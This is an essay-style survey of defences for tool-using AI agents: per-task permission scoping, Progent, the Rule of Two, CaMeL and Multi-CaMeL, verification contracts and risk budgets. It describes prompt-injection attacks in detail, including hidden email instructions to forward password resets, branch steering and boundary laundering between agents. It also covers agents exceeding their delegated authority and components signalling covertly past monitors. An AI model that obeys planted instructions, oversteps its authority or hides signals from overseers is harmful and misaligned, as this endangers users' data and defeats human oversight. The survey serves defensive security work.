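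Two of the six models above 30% fell well below it in the rerun, so the count of six is unreliable. Llama's figure was low partly because it often called a tool that didn't exist after an error. But the original measure also understates the problem. Kimi looks fairly careful by that measure, yet it used a powerful tool in 87.3% of scenarios. Claude's rate was low partly because it usually reported the errors and stopped, leaving about 80% of the tasks unfinished.

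The rerun also tested a simple remedy, labeling each tool with its level of privilege. With labels alone, the models mostly tried the less powerful tools first and then moved to more powerful ones anyway. Combining labels with an instruction to prefer less powerful tools worked better. Qwen3.5-397B finished 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. Yang and colleagues found that further training worked better than an instruction alone, cutting over-privileged choices in Qwen3-8B from 64.9% to 27.0%.

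Newer, stronger models also use more privilege than their tasks need. *FORTIS* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, without giving them privilege labels. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes the result as substantial over-privilege. In a broader test, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of delegated tasks across 6,864 runs. Ordinary task pressures led to more overstepping than malicious instructions did, and more reasoning effort didn't reliably prevent it.

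Instructions and training make an agent less likely to choose a powerful tool it doesn't need, but they still leave the choice to the model, whereas withholding the tool removes that option.

### From fixed roles to rules for one task

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes limits on which tools an agent can see, which it can use at the current step, what its requests may contain, how much data it gets back, and what authority it can pass to a helper agent. Finer limits prevent more misuse, but setting them requires more knowledge of the task.

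The simplest method is a fixed role. An administrator lists the permissions a department's work may require, and every agent in that department gets all of them. Nothing an attacker writes can add to the list. However, the list has to cover every task the department might do, so most of the permissions are unnecessary for any given task.

A policy written in code can be much more exact. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a program between the agent and its tools. Each rule in the policy names a tool and sets conditions on the details of the request. For instance, a rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. The program applies rules that forbid a request before rules that allow one, and it blocks any request that matches no rule. The check uses no model, so the same request always gets the same answer under the same policy.

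An organisation can write permanent permission rules by hand, but it can't write a new set for every request. Progent therefore has a language model write a policy for each task, using only the user's request and the list of tools. The model can propose changes as the agent gathers more information, but these changes are risky because the new information may include an attacker's instructions.

Progent checks policy changes with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. It accepts a new policy automatically only if that policy allows no tool calls that the old one didn't. Any other change requires approval from a person or a standing rule.

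Suppose Alice asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email she sent herself. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarising her recent emails and posting the summary to her Slack account, so the model that writes the policy proposes adding tools for reading email and sending Slack messages. This is an expansion and needs approval. Once the agent has looked up Alice's Slack name, the model narrows the rule so that messages can go only to her, which Progent accepts automatically. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the agent tries to follow it, Progent blocks the action because no rule allows sending email. If the attack also causes the model to propose allowing this, the change is another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

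Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo expanded the agent's permissions.

The main tests approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% attack success rate is therefore mostly due to the model rarely writing a policy the attacker could use, and the solver's guarantee contributed little. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but a user who approves 93% of requests wouldn't review them that carefully.

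A low attack rate can also hide permissions that a policy left open. If the agent ignores an injected instruction, the benchmark never tests whether the policy would have stopped the resulting request. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) test this directly by offering each defence tool calls that the task doesn't need. One task is to raise a rent payment, and an attacker wants to redirect a different payment. Both requests use the same tool, so a policy that lists only tool names has to allow both or neither. The researchers score a defence by

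leakage = (total weight of the unnecessary calls it allows) ÷ (total weight of the unnecessary calls offered).

The weights run from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that involves money or another person. In tests of five defences, including Progent and Claude Code's automatic reviewer, neither attack rates nor task completion rates predicted leakage. Two defences with almost equal leakage differed by 37 percentage points in the share of tasks they completed.

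Later systems change who writes the policy or what it covers. *AGENTCAP* (2026) uses policies written in advance for each area of work, with rules that require the agent to gather certain information before it changes anything. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) attaches permissions to each agent, because a single policy for a task can't give two agents working on that task different powers.

PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth*, goes furthest in deriving permission from the task. The bank or other service receives the user's request directly and uses its own model to work out which call to expect. If the request is to pay a quarter of a $400 balance, the service accepts a $100 payment to the right recipient but stops a $101 payment and asks the user. The bank that holds the account digitally signs the balance, so the agent can't alter it. In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks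 and blocked all 634 improper calls. However, Sharma and colleagues assume that the request is unambiguous and that the user has reviewed it carefully. Every service would also have to adopt the system.

### Noyan's test of predicted permissions

An approach that needs less computation uses a small classifier to predict which permissions a task needs from its description. In September 2026, independent researcher Halil Burak Noyan tested this in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, using 600 task descriptions for an invented company with six departments. A language model generated the descriptions and labelled each with the minimum permissions it required from a list of 15. An independent expert check confirmed almost all the labels.

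Noyan trained the classifier on 500 descriptions and kept 100 for testing. The classifier has 355 million parameters, far fewer than the models that run agents. The full system grants a permission only if three layers allow it: a fixed limit for the department's role, the classifier, and a short list of forbidden pairs of permissions.

Noyan measured how much of an agent's permission exposure, weighted by risk, each design removed compared with an agent that holds all 15 permissions for every task. Each permission counts for one, two or three points depending on its risk, and the 15 total 31 points.

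| Design | Weighted exposure removed | Tasks denied a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Role limits | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role limits and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| Role limits, classifier and forbidden pairs | 84.4% | 23% |

Role limits are a more realistic baseline than an agent with every permission, which is easy to beat. The classifier removed 78.3% of the exposure that role limits left. Refusing permissions also raises the score, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. On average, the classifier left 4.89 of the 31 points in place, and only 0.53 of those were unnecessary, so little excess access remained.

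Denying a needed permission to 21% of tasks is the more serious weakness. Before running the experiments, Noyan decided that a system fit for real use must keep this figure below 10% and reach a precision (the share of granted permissions that the task needed) of at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general model given six examples, denied a needed permission to 11% of tasks but granted more unneeded permissions.

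Such denials can also weaken security. If an agent has to ask for help with one task in five, its users get many more requests, and they're likely to approve almost all of them.

The other layers added little while the classifier was working. Role limits removed another 0.2 points of exposure, but only by taking away permissions that two of the tasks needed. The list of forbidden pairs had no effect because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair.

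Noyan argues that the obstacle is now the permissions themselves, which are too broad. A quarter of the unnecessary grants were for permission to read the database, which covers both harmless and sensitive records. Even a better classifier couldn't grant access to the harmless records without also granting access to the sensitive ones, because both require the same permission.

The tasks and their labels came from the same written company policy, and the classifier was trained and tested on the same six departments. It might do worse in a new department or a real company. Predicting permissions doesn't seem easy for large models either. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* used a harder test, in which models had to work out which files a coding task needed to read, write or run in 120 realistic cases. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable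 Terminal and MCP Agents*, even leading models both withheld access that the task required and granted access that it didn't.

### Why combinations matter more than single permissions

Noyan's forbidden pairs address a danger that checking permissions one at a time can miss. In the GitHub attack, the agent read a public issue, read private code and published text. Each action is routine, and a user could reasonably allow any one of them. Together they let a stranger instruct the agent to fetch private data and publish it where the stranger could read it.

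The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". In October 2025, Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule, the Agents Rule of Two. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three things in one session: untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to change something or communicate externally. For example, an agent that reads strangers' messages and private files can't send the files anywhere if it has no way to communicate externally.

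The rule has to cover the whole session, because taking away a permission doesn't erase what the agent has already read. Parkinson and colleagues build this into their elastic scheme, in which agents lease extra permissions at a price. In their worked example, which is an illustration and not an experiment, an agent under attack reads private repositories and later loses access to them. When it tries to publish to a public repository, the system still refuses, because the private code may remain in the agent's context.

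Such a rule works only if the tools are labelled correctly. If someone overlooks a channel that can send data out, the agent can hold all three elements while appearing to follow the rule. In the Cowork leak, the overlooked channel was Anthropic's own API.

The Rule of Two also blocks ordinary work. The agent that summarises a supplier's contract reads text from an outsider, has access to a private folder and sends email. It couldn't do all three in one session without an exception. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that either the owner approves each such use or a trusted process cleans the material before it passes to a separate session.

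Noyan measured the effect of applying rules against combining certain permissions too early. The rules forbid reading a database while making web requests or emailing outsiders, and reading an uploaded file while making web requests. Some departments are exempt from the database rules because their normal work requires those combinations. With the classifier switched off, the rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments and none in the other three. They also blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks in the affected departments.

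Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 were blocked unnecessarily. They never needed both permissions in a dangerous pair, but the system removed one because the role included both. Noyan proposes blocking one permission only after the agent has used the other, but hasn't tested this. *AGENTCAP* also forbids agents from holding dangerous combinations of permissions at the same time, under a policy fixed before the tests begin.

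### What is new, and whether the task text can be trusted

The rule of granting only the permissions a task needs dates from 1975. Companies applied it to roles instead of tasks because changing an employee's permissions for every assignment would have taken too much time. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and issue permissions for that task alone. This makes per-task permissions practical, and the gap between 27.9% and 84.4% is a first estimate of their benefit.

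Unlike safeguards that watch an agent's behaviour, Noyan's classifier also doesn't have to become more capable as agents do, because it assesses the request and not the agent. An agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable it is.

Attackers can write text too, and how much this matters depends on where their text appears. If the supplier hides an instruction in the contract, the instruction can't add permissions, because the classifier has already run before the agent opens the file. Progent provides good evidence for this case. With the first policy fixed for the whole task, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 39.9% without Progent.

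Some tasks require permissions that can't be predicted from the user's request, because the request sends the agent elsewhere for instructions. For example, the agent's need for Slack can't be predicted from Alice's request to carry out a to-do list. The extra permissions have to be based on text the agent finds later, some of which an attacker may have written. Progent can flag the added permissions, but someone still has to judge whether they are justified.

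The objection is strongest when the attacker's words are in the request itself, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise. A classifier that read that prompt could correctly conclude that the task required both reading the cloud credentials and sending data out. Noyan accepts that the classifier will grant too many permissions if someone has tampered with the description. Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is honest.

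Coding projects have a similar weakness in the rule files that tell agents how to work on them. An attacker can edit such a file to make an agent request access it doesn't need. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that removes one requested permission at a time and reruns the task. If the result still passes its tests, the permission wasn't necessary and the system marks the file as suspicious. This works for well-tested software, but few office tasks have comparable tests.

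Role limits and forbidden pairs still apply if an attacker fools the classifier, because they don't depend on the task description. But in Noyan's company, role limits remove only 27.9% of the weighted exposure, and forbidden pairs reduce the rest only slightly in half the departments. All 600 test descriptions were legitimate, so nobody yet knows how often an attacker could fool the classifier. The 84.4% figure applies to honest requests, so 27.9% is safer to plan around when an attacker has helped to write the request.

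## Dividing work among limited components

A system that sets permissions has to rely on the request it reads, which an attacker may have helped write. Decomposition instead protects the user by dividing the work, so that the component that reads the attacker's words doesn't have to be the one that can act on them.

### One email assistant, built two ways

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses an email assistant as a case study. The assistant has the same access as its user, so the user gains nothing by tricking it, but outsiders can, and any of them can send it a message. They may want to steal information from the mailbox, send email in the user's name, or delete a warning before the user sees it.

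Suppose a user asks an assistant to deal with a message that appears to be from a customer asking when an order will arrive. The sender has also hidden an instruction in white text to find the latest password-reset email and forward it to another address.

In the simplest design, one model has tools for searching, reading and sending email. The agent loop passes the message to the model, which treats the hidden instruction as part of its task. The model requests a search, receives the password-reset email and then requests to send that email to the attacker. Each step uses a permission that the assistant needs for ordinary work.

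Delegation Risk sketches an alternative with a router written in code, several narrow workers, a verifier and a human gate. An email assistant on that plan might look like this:

| Component | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Router (ordinary code) | The user's request and the other components' outputs | Run the steps in a fixed order, look up an order, send an approved reply |
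| Reader (a model) | The customer's message | Fill in a form with the type of question and the order number |
| Writer (a model) | The form and the delivery record | Draft a reply |
| Checker (mostly code) | The draft and the sender's address | Accept or reject the draft |
| Human gate | The draft and its recipient | Approve or refuse |

The hidden instruction still reaches the reader and may well fool it. But the reader has no tools, and the form has no field for an address or an instruction, so the worst the reader can do is pick the wrong type of question or give the wrong order number. The router checks that the order belongs to the sender, and the writer never sees the original message. The checker confirms that the reply is going to the sender and contains no links or invisible characters. An attack that could have stolen a password-reset email now leads, at worst, to an unhelpful answer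 about a delivery.

Most of this protection comes from limiting what the reader can enter in the form. If the form had a free-text box for "what the customer wants", the reader could copy the instruction into that box, and the writer might follow it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend outputs that code can check, such as a number or a yes-or-no answer.

Some requests don't fit on a form. One of the paper's examples is a request to answer an email by finding whatever the sender asks for in the user's recent messages. The sender's words have to determine what the assistant looks for, and the writer needs material from the mailbox, so an attacker can ask for something sensitive. The human gate may not catch the theft, because a hijacked writer could encode the stolen data in characters that don't show on the screen.

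### Older versions of the idea

Programmers divided software this way long before language models existed. In privilege separation, a small process keeps the powerful permissions while another process, with almost none, handles data from outside. OpenSSH, a common program for logging in to remote computers, adopted this design in 2002. An attacker who takes over the outward-facing process gains little, because that process can make only a few kinds of request to the privileged one. The email reader and the router have the same relationship.

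AI safety researchers first studied decomposition as a way to solve hard problems, not to contain AI agents. In research on factored cognition, they examined whether people could solve a problem by splitting it into small questions, with each person answering one question and knowing little about the rest. In a 2018 paper, Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei described amplification, in which a person works with several copies of an AI model that answer subquestions. A new model learns to imitate the combined answers, and the process repeats.

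Amplification was meant to let people supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to judge directly. It resembles containment in dividing work into small subtasks, but it doesn't limit the damage each component could do. In Delegation Risk, Gooen also points out that amplification uses human judgement as its standard. His framework would rely more on forecasts and on evaluation by AI systems. He thinks this works only if something prevents those systems from scheming.

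Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services (2019) is closer to containment. It proposes that advanced AI could consist of many services with bounded tasks, rather than a single agent pursuing its own goals. Gooen objects that general-purpose models have made it less practical to train a separate system for each task, and that companies have commercial reasons to build agents. He therefore accepts agents as coordinators and tries to keep the components beneath them narrow.

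### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The email router works because the steps are the same every time. A general assistant needs a model to plan the steps, and an attacker can try to influence that model. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed using two models to prevent this. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

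If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email. The controller stores the text under a label, such as VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the label. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller sends the email text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display VAR2. Because the privileged model never receives the text of the email or the summary, nothing in them can change its next step.

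Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through undoes the protection. Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind identified another flaw. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different one. The document then goes to the attacker even though the plan hasn't changed.

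The DeepMind researchers' own system, CaMeL (2025), addresses this flaw. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Bob's address came from the notes, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted too. Before the email goes out, the interpreter applies a policy, which might allow known addresses and ask the user about any others.

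The interpreter's tags record where each value came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of CaMeL, traces this approach to computer security research from the 1970s and 1980s. CaMeL calls the tags capabilities, but it attaches them to data, whereas the capabilities of the 1960s were tokens that a program held. CaMeL's tags can therefore restrict where information goes after a program has read it, which least privilege alone can't do.

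### CaMeL's results and costs

CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). But *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. Tokens are the small units of text that models process.

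*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that CaMeL roughly doubles the number of model calls, which often makes it too slow for customer service. Reusing plans for common requests and extracting routine data with ordinary code cut token use and delay by up to half in internal tests. Someone also has to write and update the policies. Policies that often refer decisions to users add to the approvals that people grant without reading.

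Researchers have taken up the design quickly despite these obstacles. Microsoft's Fides also hides untrusted text from the planner, but it plans one action at a time. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts both systems to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Because the planner can't see the screen, its program needs a branch for everything that might appear there, such as a cookie notice. The plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 on AgentDojo.

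Foerster and colleagues report that their version of CaMeL keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance when it is allowed five attempts at each task. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved without protection, the protected agent solved 62 in at least one of five attempts. With a single attempt it solved 31, or 28%, which is the more realistic figure for a user who wants a job done once. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and Fides used 29.6 times as many because it calls the planner at every step.

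A fixed plan also leaves attackers some influence. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. In this kind of attack, which the researchers call branch steering, the attacker can't add a step to the plan but can affect which of the planned steps runs. Having a second, different model check the first didn't reliably stop these attacks.

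### When one agent instructs another

Protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect a team of them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a team made up of a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL. The user asked the team to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. The researchers had planted in the database an instruction to email the same information to an outside address.

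The database agent and the coordinator correctly treated the planted text as untrusted data. But the coordinator then included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treats the coordinator as its user. The notification agent took the planted instruction as part of that request and sent the email as well as the Slack message.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to another. They prove that in any team with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data shape the team's plan. The proof assumes that agents can use one tool's result in a request to another, which most useful agents can do.

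Multi-CaMeL gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data. Anything that came from a tool can travel only through the data channel, which the receiving agent's planner can't read.

To test this, they divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialised agents under a coordinator. In the office tasks, email, calendar and files each had a separate agent. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each setup. The table shows the share that succeeded.

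| Model | Tools divided, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Dividing the tools still left GPT-4.1 open to more than a third of the attacks. The large improvement came from controlling what untrusted text could do. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't make it immune, since in a large public competition, attackers who adapted their methods beat every leading model.

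The protection made the agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points across the five models and 0.85 points for the two strongest.

Most failures happened because the agents had committed to a plan before seeing the data. In several cases, an agent couldn't find records for the requested machine or dates and returned records for similar ones instead, and the coordinator's program continued anyway. A planner can't notice such errors if it can't read untrusted data, though the same restriction prevents the data from misleading it.

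### ElBendary's checks before and after each action

An agent with few permissions may still have too much freedom to make decisions. The writer in the email example can't send anything, but it might promise a customer a refund in a draft that the user approves without much thought. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) argues for least agency, the rule that an agent gets only as much freedom to make decisions as its job requires.

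ElBendary gives each operation a contract that specifies its inputs, the conditions before and after it, and when to involve a person. The acting agent proposes a plan, and a verifier checks the plan against the contract. The agent then acts, and a verifier checks the result. Six constraints support this cycle:

- No agent verifies its own work. Each verifier handles one contract and recognises it by a cryptographic fingerprint.
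- Designers check the contracts for contradictions before deployment, and a person approves them.
- Each action carries the identifier of the business process and the particular run it belongs to.
- Agents lose their working memory at the end of each run.
- An agent can save a plan to permanent memory only if the plan matches the log of what it did.
- Ordinary code checks structural matters such as fingerprints, formats and memory resets. A language model never does.

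The last constraint separates fixed rules from judgements of meaning. Code can check whether a reply is addressed to the original sender, but it cannot judge whether the reply is misleading. ElBendary assigns such judgements to a separate layer of models and classifiers, and says the architecture guarantees nothing about how well that layer works.

ElBendary supports the design with seven propositions and a case study of résumé screening, but gives no measurements of attacks stopped, tasks completed or costs. ElBendary also assumes that nobody can tamper with the logs and that memory resets work.

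Even on those assumptions, the argument about collusion has a gap. ElBendary reasons that a secret exchange between agents would cause a mismatch between an agent's plan and the log, but the two would still match if the exchange appeared in neither. The memory check has a similar limit. It shows only that an agent followed its plan, so an agent that followed a harmful plan would pass. ElBendary accepts that this check depends on the others.

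In the case study, fixed rules can catch some manipulated outputs but not others. A candidate might hide an instruction in a résumé telling the agent to ignore the criteria. The contract permits scoring only on features such as skills, experience and certifications, so the verifier can reject an output that cites anything else. But if the instruction leads the agent to exaggerate the candidate's skills, the output has the right format and cites permitted features. Rejecting it requires a judgement about the résumé's meaning, which ElBendary's deterministic verifiers don't make.

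### Limits on knowledge, memory, communication and intelligence

The Delegation Risk Framework's *The Family of "Least X" Principles* extends least privilege to other things a component might have too much of. In the email assistant, least context means the reader gets one message and no description of the rest of the system. Least persistence means it doesn't retain the message afterwards, so an instruction planted in one message can't affect how it handles the next. Least connectivity means it can send its form only to the router.

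These limits are useful, but security engineers already had versions of all three. Lampson, for example, required a confined program to have no memory between calls. Least context also has a weakness that file permissions don't, because a capable model can still guess that something else will send the replies even if designers withhold a description of the system.

Least intelligence is more unusual. Gooen would use fixed rules wherever they can do the job, then conventional algorithms, then small specialised models, and a general model only if the others fail. This is sensible advice for choosing software. He proposes an "intelligence budget" covering things like problem-solving depth and creative reasoning, but gives no unit for measuring it. He also cites no experiments for the related claim that tight time limits make deception harder.

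Limiting some components can also move risk to others. In Gooen's example of a component that checks code for security, the checker needs access to live settings, a broad understanding of the system and the authority to reject code by itself. Restricting the other components' information makes the system more dependent on the checker.

### Deterministic output can still carry a signal

Gooen also wants components to behave predictably, because he thinks randomness lets them communicate in secret. For example, a summariser could report a vulnerability to an accomplice by switching between two phrasings. He proposes setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to zero, so that the same input produces the same output. He claims this eliminates the hidden channel.

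Gooen would look for hidden signals by running a component several times on the same input and investigating any differences between the outputs. This test can miss signals that depend on the input. Suppose the email reader begins its free-text summaries with "This customer asks" if the message contains a password and "The customer asks" if it doesn't. It would pass because its summaries of the same message would always be identical, but any component that knew the code could tell which messages contained passwords.

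Information theory makes the point exactly. If X is the input and Y is the output, the information that the output carries about the input is

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

H(Y) measures how much the output varies overall, and H(Y|X) measures how much it varies when the input stays the same. If the output is deterministic, H(Y|X) is zero and the output carries H(Y) bits about the input, so all of its variation can be used for signalling. Randomness unrelated to the input would only make the signal harder to read.

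A better test is to add a password to a message, leave everything else alone and see whether the summary changes. This tests for a property that computer scientists call noninterference. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a version in which changes to untrusted inputs don't affect the pattern of a system's actions and outputs, apart from whether it finishes. This version is stricter than CaMeL's guarantee because it rules out branch steering.

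The reader can't fully meet that standard, because it must report what a message contains. The designer can limit how much the reader reports, as Lampson suggested for covert channels. A choice among eight types of question carries at most three bits per message (log₂ 8 = 3), whereas a 100-word summary could hide far more. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that such limits may not be enough for agents that communicate strategically. Deterministic output still helps investigators, who can replay a suspicious run and get the same result.

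### The coordinator problem

A coordinator decides what the other components do and combines their results, so it can undo much of the benefit of limiting them. In Delegation Risk, Gooen proposes using an older or weaker model as the coordinator. He expects it to make ordinary mistakes more often, which verifiers would catch, but to be less likely to deceive its operators. He gives no measurements of either kind of failure.

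Experiments with separate planners suggest that performance depends more on the planner than on the model that reads the screen. When Foerster and colleagues tried three different models for reading the screen, the share of 60 tasks solved within five attempts hardly changed, at 65.0%, 66.7% and 68.3%. In a comparison of nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 and the runner-up solved 10, while the weaker planners left out steps for dealing with unexpected screens. Willison likewise notes that CaMeL's planner has to be sophisticated, whereas the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own machine.

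A weak coordinator may also be easier to hijack. In the test of divided tools, far more attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro than against the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed, but it completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attacks.

The safest coordinator is ordinary code, as in the email assistant and Gooen's own sketch, but someone must know the steps in advance. CaMeL compromises by using a capable planner and hiding untrusted text from it. This protects the planner from outsiders, but a planner with aims of its own could still write them into the program. A person or another component can, however, inspect the program before it runs.

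Using the same model for every component adds another risk, because a message that fools the reader may also fool the checker. Gooen recommends independent implementations for this reason. These help only if the components fail differently, and Foerster and colleagues' attacks got past checks by different models.

### What division costs in performance

A single agent has everything it has read in one place, but agents that share a job have to summarise what they know for one another, and the summaries leave things out. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, with matched computing budgets. The results depended heavily on the task.

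Teams with a central coordinator scored 63.1% on financial analysis, compared with 34.9% for single agents, because their members could research different sources at the same time. On planning tasks in Minecraft, the same kind of team scored 28.2%, while a single agent scored 56.8%. A single agent could make an item in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the ingredients and crafting it. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

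Teams also tended to do worse on tasks with many tools and on tasks where a single agent already scored above 45%. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams whose members didn't communicate multiplied errors by 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator. These figures measure extra work in the agents' records, but the share of tasks that teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

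Other comparisons found smaller differences. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) ran one agent and six multi-agent systems on GAIA, a set of 165 research and tool-use tasks. The best system used fewer tokens than the single agent, and another used four times as many for almost the same score. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a planner and executor that shared the same tools. The pair did slightly better with a weaker model but cost 43% more, and its advantage almost vanished with Claude Opus 4.6.

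| Source | How the work was divided | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, finance | Central coordinator | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Kim and colleagues, Minecraft | Central coordinator | 56.8% | 28.2% |
| *Do More Agents Help?* | Six different systems | 37.6% | 35.8% to 46.7% |
| *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Opus 4.6 | Planner and executor with the same tools | 78.7% | 78.8% |
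| Peters-Gill and colleagues, no CaMeL | Tools split among specialised agents | 71.0% | 71.7% |

Some reported gains come from extra computing rather than from dividing the work. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies, mostly of agents that debate an answer. The multi-agent systems scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single models that could also sample several answers or use a matched budget. Agents that all start with the same information can't add new information by talking to each other.

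Another difficulty is that containment deliberately gives components different information. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, agents that each held part of the evidence scored worse than random guessing among four answers. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) points out that adding agents doesn't remove the bottleneck, because the coordinator can read only so many reports at once.

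Peters-Gill and colleagues' test comes closest to dividing work for security, because each agent had only some of the tools. This did not reduce performance on average. The 21.6-point drop on AssetOpsBench came when CaMeL also kept untrusted text from the planners. The benchmarks differ, but together the results suggest that separating information reduces performance more than separating tools does.

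### What is inherited and what is new

The basic design, which pairs a powerless reader with a guarded component that has permissions, comes from privilege separation. CaMeL's data tracking comes from research on information flow, and ElBendary's contracts adapt design by contract, a software method.

In older software, the privileged process accepted only a few fixed kinds of request. Language models exchange ordinary text, and any of it may work as a command. CaMeL restores the older kind of boundary for assistants whose tasks change with every request, by having a model write a program and ordinary code enforce it. Multi-CaMeL extends the boundary to teams of agents. Both address a failure that splitting up the tools doesn't prevent, and both have measured results.

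ElBendary applies established checks to an agent's decisions, a reasonable new use that still needs testing. Gooen's limits on memory and communication mostly restate the rules of confinement. His preference for less intelligent coordinators is more original, but it would put a weak model in the role where ability mattered most in the CaMeL experiments.

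## Pricing delegated risk and sharing it out

A designer who divides work among limited components still has to decide how much harm each one may risk. In the Delegation Risk framework, Gooen proposes doing this with a risk budget, which divides a total risk among the AI components. Access-control researchers proposed such budgets before AI agents existed, and banks and nuclear engineers have long divided a total risk among its sources.

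### The formula and a worked example

Gooen calls each way a component can cause damage a harm mode. The risk of using a component is

Delegation Risk = Σ P(harm mode) × Damage(harm mode)

The sum over all harm modes is the expected loss, which is the average loss over many repetitions. Delegation Risk applies the formula to a research assistant with three components, using illustrative numbers.

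| Component | Harm mode | Probability | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Misrepresents a paper | 0.02 | $5,000 | $100 |
| Summariser | Leaks private data | 0.001 | $50,000 | $50 |
| Code deployer | Deploys buggy code | 0.05 | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Code deployer | Deploys malicious code | 0.0001 | $1,000,000 | $100 |
| Coordinator | Sends a task to the wrong place | 0.01 | $2,000 | $20 |
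| Coordinator | Grants excessive permissions | 0.005 | $100,000 | $500 |

The summariser's risk is $150, the code deployer's is $1,100 and the coordinator's is $520, for a total of $1,770. The organisation in the example accepts an expected loss of $2,000 a month, so the assistant is within budget. The code deployer uses 55% of that budget, and Gooen suggests adding a check before deployment, cutting its permissions or having a person approve its work.

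A list like this can correct a designer's intuition. Malicious code would cost 50 times as much as buggy code, but buggy code is 500 times as likely, so its expected loss is ten times as large. A Hoover Institution paper on quantitative risk analysis argues for using numbers in general, because risk ratings in words tend to mix facts with the raters' preferences, which makes it hard to compare risks rationally.

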